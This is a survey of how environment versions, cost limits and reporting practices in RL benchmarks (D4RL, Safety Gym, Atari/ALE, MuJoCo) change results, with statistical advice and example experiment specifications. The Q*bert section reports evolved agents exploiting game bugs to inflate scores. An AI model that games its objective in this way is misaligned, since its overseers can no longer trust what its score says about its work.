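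Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, became the best-known case of mixing dataset versions. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) notes that Decision Transformer appears to use v2 data while quoting other methods' v0 scores, and *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies CQL as one of those methods. The choice of version can change which method scores higher. Decision Transformer's 82.7 on hopper-medium-replay-v2 is above CQL's earlier score of 28.6 but below CQL's v2 score of 95.0.

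Some researchers avoided the problem by producing the missing scores themselves. *d3rlpy* (2021), a library of offline algorithms, checked its version of the IQL method on v0 data. The IQL paper had no v0 scores to compare against, so *d3rlpy* got them by running the original IQL code.

### Same transitions, different endings

D4RL's AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze, show that a small correction to the data can matter too. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) explains that different versions of the AntMaze data contain exactly the same transitions, and that newer ones fix details such as episode ends marked at the wrong step. (It names v1 as the latest AntMaze version, so this may not apply to v2.)

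A wrong end marker is harmless to behaviour cloning, but it gives a method that learns values the wrong target, as a mishandled time limit does. Published scores are consistent with this. On the simplest maze, behaviour cloning scores 54.6 with v0 and 55 with v2, while IQL falls from 87.5 to 77. The v2 figures come from *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), so code differences could also have contributed to IQL's drop.

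The 2024 diffusion-policy paper found that another method, SRPO, had compared its own AntMaze v2 scores with rivals' v0 scores. The version was visible only in SRPO's source code, not in its paper. When the 2024 team ran that code on v0, SRPO averaged 60.1 over six mazes, behind two of the rivals from the original comparison, which averaged 69.6 and 79.1. (The 2024 paper prints SRPO's average as 30.1, but its six scores give 60.1.) The team kept SRPO's v2 settings, so better tuning might have recovered some of the difference.

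The Farama Foundation has since re-recorded D4RL's tasks on current software for its Minari library, and the new data are not identical to the old. IQL scores 74 on D4RL's antmaze-medium-diverse-v2 but 21.3 on Minari's similarly named antmaze/medium-diverse-v2. Minari also has new MuJoCo datasets, for which a score of 100 matches a stronger expert than in D4RL. Its Walker2d expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's, so an agent that scores 100 in D4RL would score only about 67 on Minari's scale.

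### Which changes a reader can detect

The reward changed in Meta-World, the game changed in SMAC, and the data changed in D4RL. Each change affects trained agents differently and shows up differently in a paper.

| What changed | Score of a finished agent, tested again | Score of a newly trained agent | Where the version appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward (Meta-World) | Same success rate | Can change | In old task names, but not in "MT10" or "MT50" |
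| Game (SMAC) | Can change | Can change | Only where authors state the build |
| Data (D4RL) | Same, if the 0 and 100 points stay fixed | Can change | In the full dataset name |

A reader can usually detect only a change of data from a paper's text alone, because the name used to load a D4RL dataset includes its version and many papers print that name in their tables. SRPO, however, omits the version suffix. A StarCraft map keeps its name on every build of the game, just as ALE/Pong-v5 kept its name when its defaults changed and Ant-v2 kept its name when its contact forces disappeared. A plot of rewards would identify the Meta-World version, since version 2 rewards never exceed 10 per step, but papers report success rates.

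Copied scores sometimes reveal a mismatch that the text doesn't mention. SM's scores of 71.8 and 61.0 are identical in its own paper and in the MOORE paper, which suggests that nobody reran it. If a table lists TD3+BC at about 99 points on hopper-medium, that score probably comes from the older data, even if every dataset name in the table ends in v2.

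## What environment details do to safety results, 2017 to 2026

In papers on simulated robots, "safe" usually means that an agent's average cost per episode stayed below a limit in one simulator. The environment supplies the cost and the physics, and the experimenter picks the episode length and the limit. Changing any of these can make an agent that passed fail, even if it behaves exactly as before.

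### Constrained reinforcement learning

A designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles can subtract a penalty from its reward, but has to guess the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the robot learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that researchers standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps safety out of the reward. At each step t, the environment returns a reward r(t) and a separate cost c(t), and the agent has to

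maximise E[Σ r(t)] subject to E[Σ c(t)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes and d is the limit. The paper accompanied Safety Gym, a set of robot navigation tasks that OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced on 21 November 2019. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazard area, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could be unsafe on 2.5% of steps and still comply.

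Safety Gym lets the experimenter choose the limit d, and papers use different values. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 20. *Safe CoR* (2024) gives 0.025 for one task and 0.02 for another. These are probably per-step averages, equivalent to 25 and 20 per episode. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 for the methods it compares against.

A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters. An agent that incurs no cost in 39 episodes and spends all of the fortieth in a hazard has an average cost of exactly 25. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that summed cost treats infrequent severe events like frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps.

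### The same behaviour under different episode settings

The total cost for a robot that spends 4% of its time in hazards depends on the episode's length and on how a frame-skip wrapper records cost when it repeats each action.

| Episode | Steps per action | Cost the wrapper records | Total | Limit of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | Every step | 40 | Fail |
| 500 steps | 1 | Every step | 20 | Pass |
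| 1,000 steps (500 decisions) | 2 | Last step of each pair | 20 | Pass |
| 1,000 steps (500 decisions) | 2 | Both steps | 40 | Fail |
| 2,000 steps (1,000 decisions) | 2 | Both steps | 80 | Fail |

These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. The mistake in the third row is easy to make in Safety Gym, which reports cost in the dictionary of extra information. A wrapper that adds up the rewards but passes on only the last dictionary would halve the robot's recorded cost and leave its return unchanged.

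Falling over can also lower the total. In tasks that end when the robot falls, an agent that falls early has fewer steps on which to be unsafe.

Dividing cost by the number of steps solves part of the problem, since the robot's cost rate is 0.04 in both of the first two rows. It doesn't help when the cost limit is zero. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at each step completes 61% of 500-step episodes without one, but 37% of 1,000-step episodes. The results table in *SB-TRPO* marks methods whose share of safe episodes is below 50%, so this agent would be marked if episodes lasted 1,000 steps but not if they lasted 500.

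Discounting makes an even larger difference. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define cost as a discounted sum over an endless episode. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is unsafe on a constant fraction p of steps has a discounted cost of p / (1 − 0.99) = 100p. A limit of 25 would then allow it to be unsafe a quarter of the time, ten times as often as Ray and colleagues' limit allows. But the reported results include costs above 900, and a discounted sum of zeros and ones could not exceed 100, so the limit of 25 must apply to the undiscounted sum.

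### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins.

Safety-Gymnasium kept these tasks but replaced the old mujoco-py bindings with MuJoCo's own bindings. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car models, which had oscillated excessively. They added two robots, running tasks with a speed limit, and circling tasks in which crossing a boundary incurs a cost. Results tables for both benchmarks use names such as "PointGoal1", so a reader can't tell from the name alone which version of the Point robot the agent controlled.

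Safety Gym's first results reversed an earlier ranking of two kinds of algorithm. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, solves a constrained problem at every update. Lagrangian methods instead subtract a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward, and they increase the penalty's weight while the agent exceeds the safety limit. CPO kept to its limits better than the Lagrangian methods in the 2017 work, but in Safety Gym it exceeded them in almost every environment, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met them. Ray and colleagues inferred that Safety Gym's environments were harder than the earlier ones. However, they also left out a failure predictor that the 2017 work had used, which may explain part of the difference.

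By 2023 the ranking of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to have changed again. Ray and colleagues measured violation as an agent's cost above the limit, divided by the same excess for PPO trained without a constraint. On the six Point tasks, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.05 and CPO averaged 0.35. The same calculation on Ji and colleagues' results gives 0.20 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.12 for CPO.

The difference may come from the learning code as well as from the new engine or the adjusted robot. Ji and colleagues also compared their learning library, SafePO, with OpenAI's original code, apparently on the new environments. The table gives cost as a multiple of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

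| Task | CPO, OpenAI's code | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI's code | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |
| PointButton1 | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| CarGoal1 | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| CarButton1 | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

With OpenAI's code, CPO breaks the limit on all four tasks and PPO-Lagrangian breaks it on none, as in 2019. The learning code therefore explains the apparent reversal better than the environment does. These results include no matching run of either library on the old Safety Gym, so they can't be used to measure how much the new engine and robot models changed violations, if at all.

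### Speed limits taken from trained agents

In the running tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed of a PPO agent trained for a million steps. The page lists the limits for two versions of the tasks, here rounded and presumably in metres per second:

| Robot | Version 0 | Version 1 | Change |
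| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | +98% |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | +2% |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | −40% |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | +37% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | +11% |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | +371% |

A Humanoid that runs at a steady 2 metres per second for 1,000 steps has a cost of 0 in version 0 and 1,000 in version 1. For a Hopper moving at 0.5 metres per second, the costs are reversed. These costs follow directly from the speeds, so no experiment is needed to establish them.

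The revision also changes how much a safe agent can score. At each step, Hopper is rewarded for its forward speed and gets 1 more point for staying upright, so an agent that never exceeds the speed limit can score at most about 1,373 points in version 0 and 1,740 in version 1. Ji and colleagues' best compliant Hopper scored 1,716 with only five unsafe steps, which fits version 1's speed limit but not version 0's. Their table calls the task "HopperVel", without a version number.

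These limits depend on how well one algorithm happened to learn, and so on its settings, its seeds and the physics engine. They have no connection to the speed at which a robot would hurt someone or damage itself. If an upgrade led PPO to learn faster movement and the maintainers repeated their procedure, the speed limit would rise. Such limits may be acceptable for comparing algorithms, but "safe" is an odd word for a policy that stays under them.

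### The Q*bert fault

The best-known case of an agent exploiting a fault in an Atari game comes from Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*. They trained networks with an evolution strategy. This method makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, plays a game with each, and moves the original weights towards those of the 50 best copies.

A level of Q*bert ends when the player has changed the colour of every cube. One evolved network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit.

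The network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050, because it scored low in 22 games and far higher in the other eight. Which games scored high depended on the up to 30 random no-ops at the start, since the network's weights were the same every time.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested 12 networks on Q*bert, and nine of them got exactly the same score in all 30 test games. One of the nine scored 12,775 every time. Random no-ops evidently made no difference to those networks' scores, and each network may have played essentially the same game 30 times.

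Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade original, told the BBC (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game*) that the behaviour didn't look right, but he didn't know the Atari version's code. Players in a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018) disagreed about the cause. Some suspected the emulator, but one remembered the same bug from playing on the original console, and another reported reproducing it on a console by following the agent's moves and pausing for a split second when the level ended.

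The Atari Compendium, a collection of game secrets, supports that account. Repeating the agent's exact moves, on a real cartridge or in Stella, brings out an enemy that ends the glitch, and the next round starts normally. If the player pauses slightly before the first jump, the glitch continues. In a thread started by LS650 (2018), a user later suggested that an enemy ends up one row too low and its position keeps overwriting the timer that should end the level, but the user hadn't tested the idea.

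The fault therefore probably lies in the cartridge's own program, and emulation affects the timing that triggers it. The evidence is informal, but a reproduction on a console is hard to explain if only the emulator was at fault. (ALE's correction to Q*bert in December 2017 concerned the end of the game, not the end of a level, so it probably has no bearing here.)

The exploit depended on the game and emulator as well as the agent. The training method selected for points and kept whatever produced them, but the million points also required a faulty cartridge program, an emulator that reproduced the fault, and the right start. In a corrected copy of the game, the same method might have looked well behaved because it would have had no such fault to find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test with sticky actions, which would probably have made the trigger even less reliable.

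In a second exploit from the same experiments, the agent lured an enemy next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that the agent lost a life and earned it back with the points. The Atari Compendium compares the trick to a known bug in which the player doesn't lose a life at all. A player in the 2018 forum thread described a similar trick that worked every time, so this exploit seems more likely than the first to still work after a change of emulator.

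### How much a repeatable test can show

If an agent completes n independent test episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of a violation per episode is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 episodes, that is 9.5%. But if the environment is deterministic, the start is fixed and the agent always chooses the same action in the same situation, all 30 episodes are identical, so n is effectively 1 and the bound is 95%.

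A memoriser like the Brute could pass such a test without ever reacting to a hazard. Go-Explore's networks lost much of their score when sticky actions appeared only in testing, which is more direct evidence that ordinary networks can be fragile too. Those results were game scores, so extending them to safety costs is an inference.

Safety Gym rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a path. This tests whether the agent copes with new layouts, but not with new physics, because the robot's mass, the friction and the physics engine stay the same.

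Fixed scenarios can make comparisons between agents more precise. Suppose costs vary between layouts with a standard deviation of 30, and two agents each face 100 layouts. If the agents face different layouts, the difference between their average costs has a standard error of 4.2. If they face the same layouts and their costs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.9. Fixed scenarios also let an engineer replay a failure to find its cause.

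The objection is to testing on too few scenarios, or on ones the agent trained on, not to repeatability itself. A fixed list of several hundred layouts, kept out of training and replayed identically for every agent, would avoid both problems and keep the tests repeatable. Ray and colleagues did not divide their layouts this way, but they note that their software makes it easy to do so.

Some researchers vary safety tasks on purpose. *GUARD* (2023) replaced eight hazards with eight "ghosts", another kind of obstacle, and an unconstrained agent's cost rose significantly for every robot. *CRAX* (2026) offers five kinds of constraint, on hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries, with an adjustable safety bound. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a method designed around the safety of each step and tests it on Safety-Gymnasium,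 where budgets cover whole episodes. On the CarButton task, a version of the method with a fixed penalty either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward.

These experiments change what counts as safe or how hard it is to be safe. Varying the physics is a different test, for which Ji and colleagues point to an older tool, safe-control-gym, that can disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertia. The MuJoCo changes suggest that an ordinary engine upgrade could make a compliant agent break its limit, but this is still an inference. Running the same trained agents on MuJoCo 3.4 and 3.5 could test it, because the rule for contact margins changed between those versions. A robot that used to pass a vase safely could start to incur a cost if the robot and the vase both have non-zero margins.

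## Reporting standards researchers adopted, 2017 to 2026

Calls for stricter reporting in deep RL, which uses neural networks, grew in 2017 after two studies of simulated robots. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tried to match published scores for two algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. DDPG trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. Papers that used TRPO as a baseline on HalfCheetah had trained it for different amounts of time and reported best average returns from 2,889 to 4,855. One other paper had reported an average return, 1,914, rather than a best average.

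The choice of statistic accounts for some of that spread. In Islam and colleagues' own TRPO runs on Hopper, the average return after 500 training iterations was 2,021, while the maximum average return for the same agents was 3,229, or 60% higher.

### Ten identical runs

Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah-v1, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). On Hopper, the same procedure gave a p-value of 0.18. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the HalfCheetah experiment with identical figures. The two papers share three authors, so this is a single result.

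Two random groups of five runs, identical except for their seeds, differed significantly. This shows that results from five seeds can be misleading, but not how often. A valid test at the 5% level should find such a difference only about once in 20 tries. Either this split was unlucky, or the test, which was averaged over the whole of training, finds significant differences too easily.

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO from three codebases with the same learning settings and network size. The table gives average returns with standard errors over five seeds.

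| TRPO code | HalfCheetah-v1 | Hopper-v1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The Baselines code ranked last on one robot and first on the other. A third experiment compared four algorithms on four robots, including ACKTR, which is also related to TRPO. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
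| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah-v1 | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
| Hopper-v1 | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
| Walker2d-v1 | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |
| Swimmer-v1 | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

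DDPG ranks first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three environments, while TRPO does the reverse. A paper that tested only on HalfCheetah could have presented DDPG as the best of the four algorithms. Swimmer returns can also mislead, because a robot that curls up and flails can earn about 130 points without swimming properly. Henderson and colleagues therefore asked researchers to publish videos as well as returns, and to report every learning setting, implementation detail and evaluation method for both the new algorithm and the baselines.

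### How many seeds an environment effect needs

Suppose a laboratory upgrades MuJoCo and its HalfCheetah agents score 200 points higher. If returns have standard deviation s across seeds, the average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

For the original TRPO code above, a standard error of 140 over five seeds implies that s is about 313. With five seeds on each engine, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 198, so a gain of 200 points is about what chance alone would produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 200-point effect at the 5% level, the laboratory must reduce that standard error to about 200/2.8, which takes 39 seeds per engine. DDPG's returns in the same study vary more than four times as much, so detecting the same effect would take about 720 seeds per engine.

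Using the same seeds on both engines helps little, because the runs soon diverge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", and that also applies to a comparison of two environment versions with one seed each.

Seeds matter for claims about what newly trained agents will do. They aren't needed to establish effects that follow directly from the code, such as Ant-v4 giving one point more reward than Ant-v5 when the robot falls.

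### The 2017 Atari protocol

In the same year, Machado and colleagues proposed a standard protocol for Atari. It is best known for sticky actions, but most of its recommendations are about how researchers measure and report learning.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Sticky actions with probability 0.25 | Agents can memorise action sequences |
| End episodes only at game over | The lost-life signal is game-specific information, and papers differ on whether they use it |
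| Train for a fixed number of frames, counting skipped ones | With a fixed number of episodes, agents that survive longer get more training data |
| Tune learning settings on a few games and test on the rest | Settings can fit the test games |
| Report the average of the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames | A single best score hides unstable learning |

The last recommendation replaced a common practice from DQN's time, which was to test an agent repeatedly during training and report the best version's score. That score is too high on average because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If ten versions of an agent are equally good, the best measured score will exceed their true level by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, on average. Reporting the best score also hides later collapses in performance. In Centipede, Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST reached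 a high score early and then lost it. DQN had its highest score at the end of training in only 35 of 60 games.

Machado and colleagues list their action set, frame skip and time limit in a table of parameters, not among the recommendations they argue for. "We follow Machado et al." is therefore ambiguous about whether researchers used those settings. SABER, for example, kept the 18 actions but dropped the time limit.

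### Checklists, version numbers and run logs

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes a broader reproducibility programme that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019. The programme included a code submission policy, a challenge in which the community tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors completed on submission.

The code policy probably matters most for environment settings, because the code contains the wrappers and options even when the paper omits them. But code without package versions doesn't fully specify the environment. For example, a script that loads ALE/Pong-v5 with its default settings runs a different task depending on whether the ale-py release is from before or after February 2022.

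Gym's developers put a version number in every environment ID and promised to raise it whenever a change could affect results. They did this when they corrected Pendulum's physics, so readers can see that the environment changed. But they did not raise the number when the contact forces in Ant disappeared or when the Humanoid model changed, and ALE's maintainers later changed the v5 defaults without a new number. The rule also depends on somebody noticing that results could change, which is hard when the cause is a new release of a physics engine that other people maintain.

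A version number helps researchers repeat an experiment only if the old version still runs. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks and keeps versions 2 to 4 for reproducibility, with limited support for 2 and 3. Gymnasium no longer includes version 1, so it can't load the tasks that Islam, Henderson and their colleagues used to make the case for reproducibility. Even when an old task version still runs, the physics engine may differ, because version 4 accepts any MuJoCo release from 2.1.3 onwards.

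Shared run logs supply some of this missing information. The Open RL Benchmark collects training runs from several RL libraries and stores each run's settings and software versions with its results. Researchers can then check which environment produced a curve, or compute a statistic that the original paper left out. Machado and colleagues had already published their full learning curves so that others could compute such statistics.

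### Interval estimates and the interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues looked for better ways to report results from a handful of runs, since few laboratories can run dozens of seeds on dozens of games. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

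The median score across games was very unstable. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement of one algorithm over another took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The median was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, which was more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

Differences in which score researchers reported mattered even more. The paper that introduced the CURL algorithm reported the highest score from several evaluations, while other papers reported the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated an older algorithm, DER, the way the CURL paper had, it scored far above CURL's published result, so CURL's apparent lead had come from the scoring method.

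They recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an agent plays four games with two runs each:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| D | 6.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

In order, the eight scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.4, 6.0 and 14.0. Without the two lowest and the two highest,

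IQM = (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.90.

The mean is 3.0, almost all of it from game D, and the median of the four game averages is 0.85.

These statistics also respond differently when the environment changes. If a longer episode limit doubled the scores in game D, the mean would rise to 5.5, but the median and IQM would stay the same. If a bug reduced both scores in game A to zero, the IQM would fall to 0.85 and the median would stay the same. The IQM's resistance to outliers helps when comparing algorithms, but it can also hide an environment effect confined to a few extreme games, as the effect of time limits often is.

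Agarwal and colleagues show uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. They resample each game's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and recompute the IQM across all games. For example, one resample might include game A's score of 0.5 twice, game C's score of 1.4 twice, and both runs of B and D, which gives an IQM of 1.05. The middle 95% of the IQMs from many thousands of resamples form the interval. The two runs per game in this example are far too few in practice, since the intervals were too narrow with three runs and reliable from about ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends bootstrap intervals by default, and intervals based on Student's t-distribution where the data meet the assumptions of that method.

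Such an interval describes variation between runs in one fixed environment. It does not cover differences between emulator releases, so even a narrow interval does not make a score comparable with a competing method's score from another version.

### One protocol or explicit settings

Machado and colleagues wanted a common protocol largely because rerunning other people's algorithms takes so much computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days, or roughly four GPU-days per run. If every laboratory uses the same settings, a researcher can use another laboratory's published score instead of rerunning the algorithm.

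Castro describes his discussion of Atari settings as a warning about unstated choices, not a prescription. He asks researchers to state exactly which decision problem their settings define, including the discount factors used for training and evaluation. He also wants them to explain their choice of training length, tune and test on different games, analyse games individually, and prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied and easy to extend. In practice, this means publishing the code, the library versions and all learning settings.

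His own comparison of DQN and Rainbow shows why a common protocol might not be enough. Either algorithm could rank higher on the same runs, depending on which games he included in the average.

I see no deep conflict between having a default protocol and expecting papers to describe the one they used. A study of reaction time has to vary the frame skip, so no single protocol could accommodate it. But researchers can't reuse scores from a paper with different settings, however well it describes them, so disclosure alone doesn't save the work that Machado and colleagues wanted to save.

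Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that ranking algorithms deserves so much effort. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments, treated the results as the true performance, and checked how often confidence intervals from smaller samples missed it. They concluded that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm on each environment. At four GPU-days a run, 100 seeds of one algorithm on 57 Atari games would take about 62 years on a single GPU.

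Jordan and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict that of Agarwal and colleagues, who were satisfied with ten runs, because the two tests differ. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, and they averaged with the mean. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm's interval at a time and used the median and the IQM.

Jordan and colleagues' more basic objection is that a ranking shows which algorithm did well but not why. They prefer controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In one, they studied the effect of an environment setting by changing how often a simple maze moved the agent at random and measuring how much time two exploration methods spent in the farthest room. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea also works outside such experiments.

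Other researchers answer that rankings usually stay the same when settings change. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* predicted this for StarCraft, and Rainbow beat DQN both with and without sticky actions in the Dopamine experiments. Machado and colleagues found that DQN and Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST won the same number of games under the new protocol, which was consistent with earlier work.

If algorithm A leads B by g points, and a change of settings moves their scores by a and b, the ranking reverses only when b − a is greater than g, so a change that affects both scores equally never reverses it. Sticky actions reversed Sarsa's 50-point lead over DQN in Space Invaders because b − a was 154. Large leads are therefore fairly safe, but many papers report small ones, and the *Meta-World+* results show that even a 17-point lead can come mostly from the environment.

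### What papers in 2025 and 2026 report

Some recent work follows the 2017 advice closely. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) uses sticky actions, all 18 actions and game-over termination on 57 games, with five seeds. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses the same three settings on ten games, with five runs each, and reports the interquartile mean with 95% bootstrap intervals. It scores each run over the last 10% of training, so the result can't be taken from the run's best point.

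Machado co-wrote both papers, so they are weak evidence that the wider field has adopted his protocol. Even here, five runs is too few to meet Islam and colleagues' advice to average over more than five.

Software defaults probably influence practice more than papers do. A researcher who loads a current v5 game with default settings gets sticky actions, as the 2017 paper advises, but not the full action set used in its experiments. Pham, Vaze and Chin used v5 games in their 2026 study of PPO, so they would have had this combination unless they overrode the defaults. Researchers can miss a default even in a careful comparison, as Hundal and colleagues at first did with episode limits in their study of PPO libraries.

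I would not estimate how many papers follow these standards from examples like these. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 91% compared algorithms on benchmarks and 35% tested how an algorithm works. Their survey counted kinds of experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how many of those papers named their emulator or engine.

### Two experiments specified in full

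The specifications below are examples, with settings chosen to be easy to repeat. Each experiment compares two groups of agents that differ in one environment option. Both groups use Python 3.11, Gymnasium 1.1.1, Stable-Baselines3 2.7.0 and PyTorch 2.7.1, and a published lock file should fix the version of every other package. Unlisted learning settings keep their Stable-Baselines3 2.7.0 defaults.

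| | Atari | MuJoCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does DQN score differently in Breakout with 18 actions than with four? | Does PPO score differently in Ant when it observes contact forces? |
| Simulator | ale-py 0.11.2 | MuJoCo 3.3.0 |
| Environment | ALE/Breakout-v5, supplied game file, mode 0, difficulty 0 | Ant-v5, supplied robot file |
| Option that differs | full_action_space: true or false | include_cfrc_ext_in_observation: true or false |
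| Time per decision | Built-in frame skip 1, wrapper frame skip 4 | 5 physics steps of 0.01 seconds |
| Randomness | Stickiness 0.25, drawn every frame; no no-op starts | Starting noise of scale 0.1 |
| Observation | Last two frames in grey, max-pooled, 84 by 84; four stacked, with copies of the first image after a reset | 105 or 27 numbers, not normalised |
| Reward | Change in score, clipped to between −1 and 1 for training only | Forward speed + 1 if healthy − 0.5 × squared actions − 0.0005 × squared contact forces, each force clipped to between −1 and 1 |
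| Termination | Game over | Torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0, or invalid physics values |
| Truncation | 108,000 frames | 1,000 decisions |
| Algorithm | DQN with the library's image network; discount 0.99; Adam, learning rate 0.0001; replay buffer 100,000; batch 32; learning starts after 100,000 decisions, then one update every 4; target network copied every 1,000 decisions; random actions fall from 100% to 1% over the first tenth of training | PPO with two layers of 64 tanh units; discount 0.99; learning rate 0.0003; 2,048 decisions per update from one environment; batch 64; 10 passes; clip range 0.2; λ = 0.95 |
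| Training | 50 million frames (12.5 million decisions) | 3 million decisions |
| Seeds | 0 to 19 in each group | 0 to 19 in each group |
| Score | Average unclipped return of the last 100 completed training episodes, at 10 and 50 million frames | Average return of the last 100 completed training episodes |

In both experiments, the algorithm bootstraps when an episode is truncated but not when it terminates. In the Atari experiment, the wrapper that records scores must go inside the one that clips rewards, or the log will contain clipped returns. No wrapper presses "fire", so the agent must learn to serve the ball. In Ant, both groups receive the same contact penalty, which avoids the mistake in the version 4 experiment, where the observation and the reward changed together.

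For both, a program resamples the 20 scores in each group with replacement, subtracts one average from the other, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the differences. If the interval for Ant ran from −300 to 400, the researchers should conclude that 20 seeds were too few to tell whether contact forces make a difference. They would publish all 40 final scores and the learning curves.

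The Atari experiment would take about 40 GPU-days, based on Agarwal and colleagues' estimate of computing requirements. Before running it, a second laboratory can check that it has the same environment as the first. The first laboratory publishes a reset seed, a list of a few hundred actions, and the resulting observations and rewards. The second replays the actions from that seed and compares the results, exactly for Breakout but only over the first few steps for Ant, because rounding errors can grow.

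## Environment settings in tests of language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the benchmark's standard software it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. On that standard software it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Faisal puts at 81.2%. (Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% for Fable in November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.)

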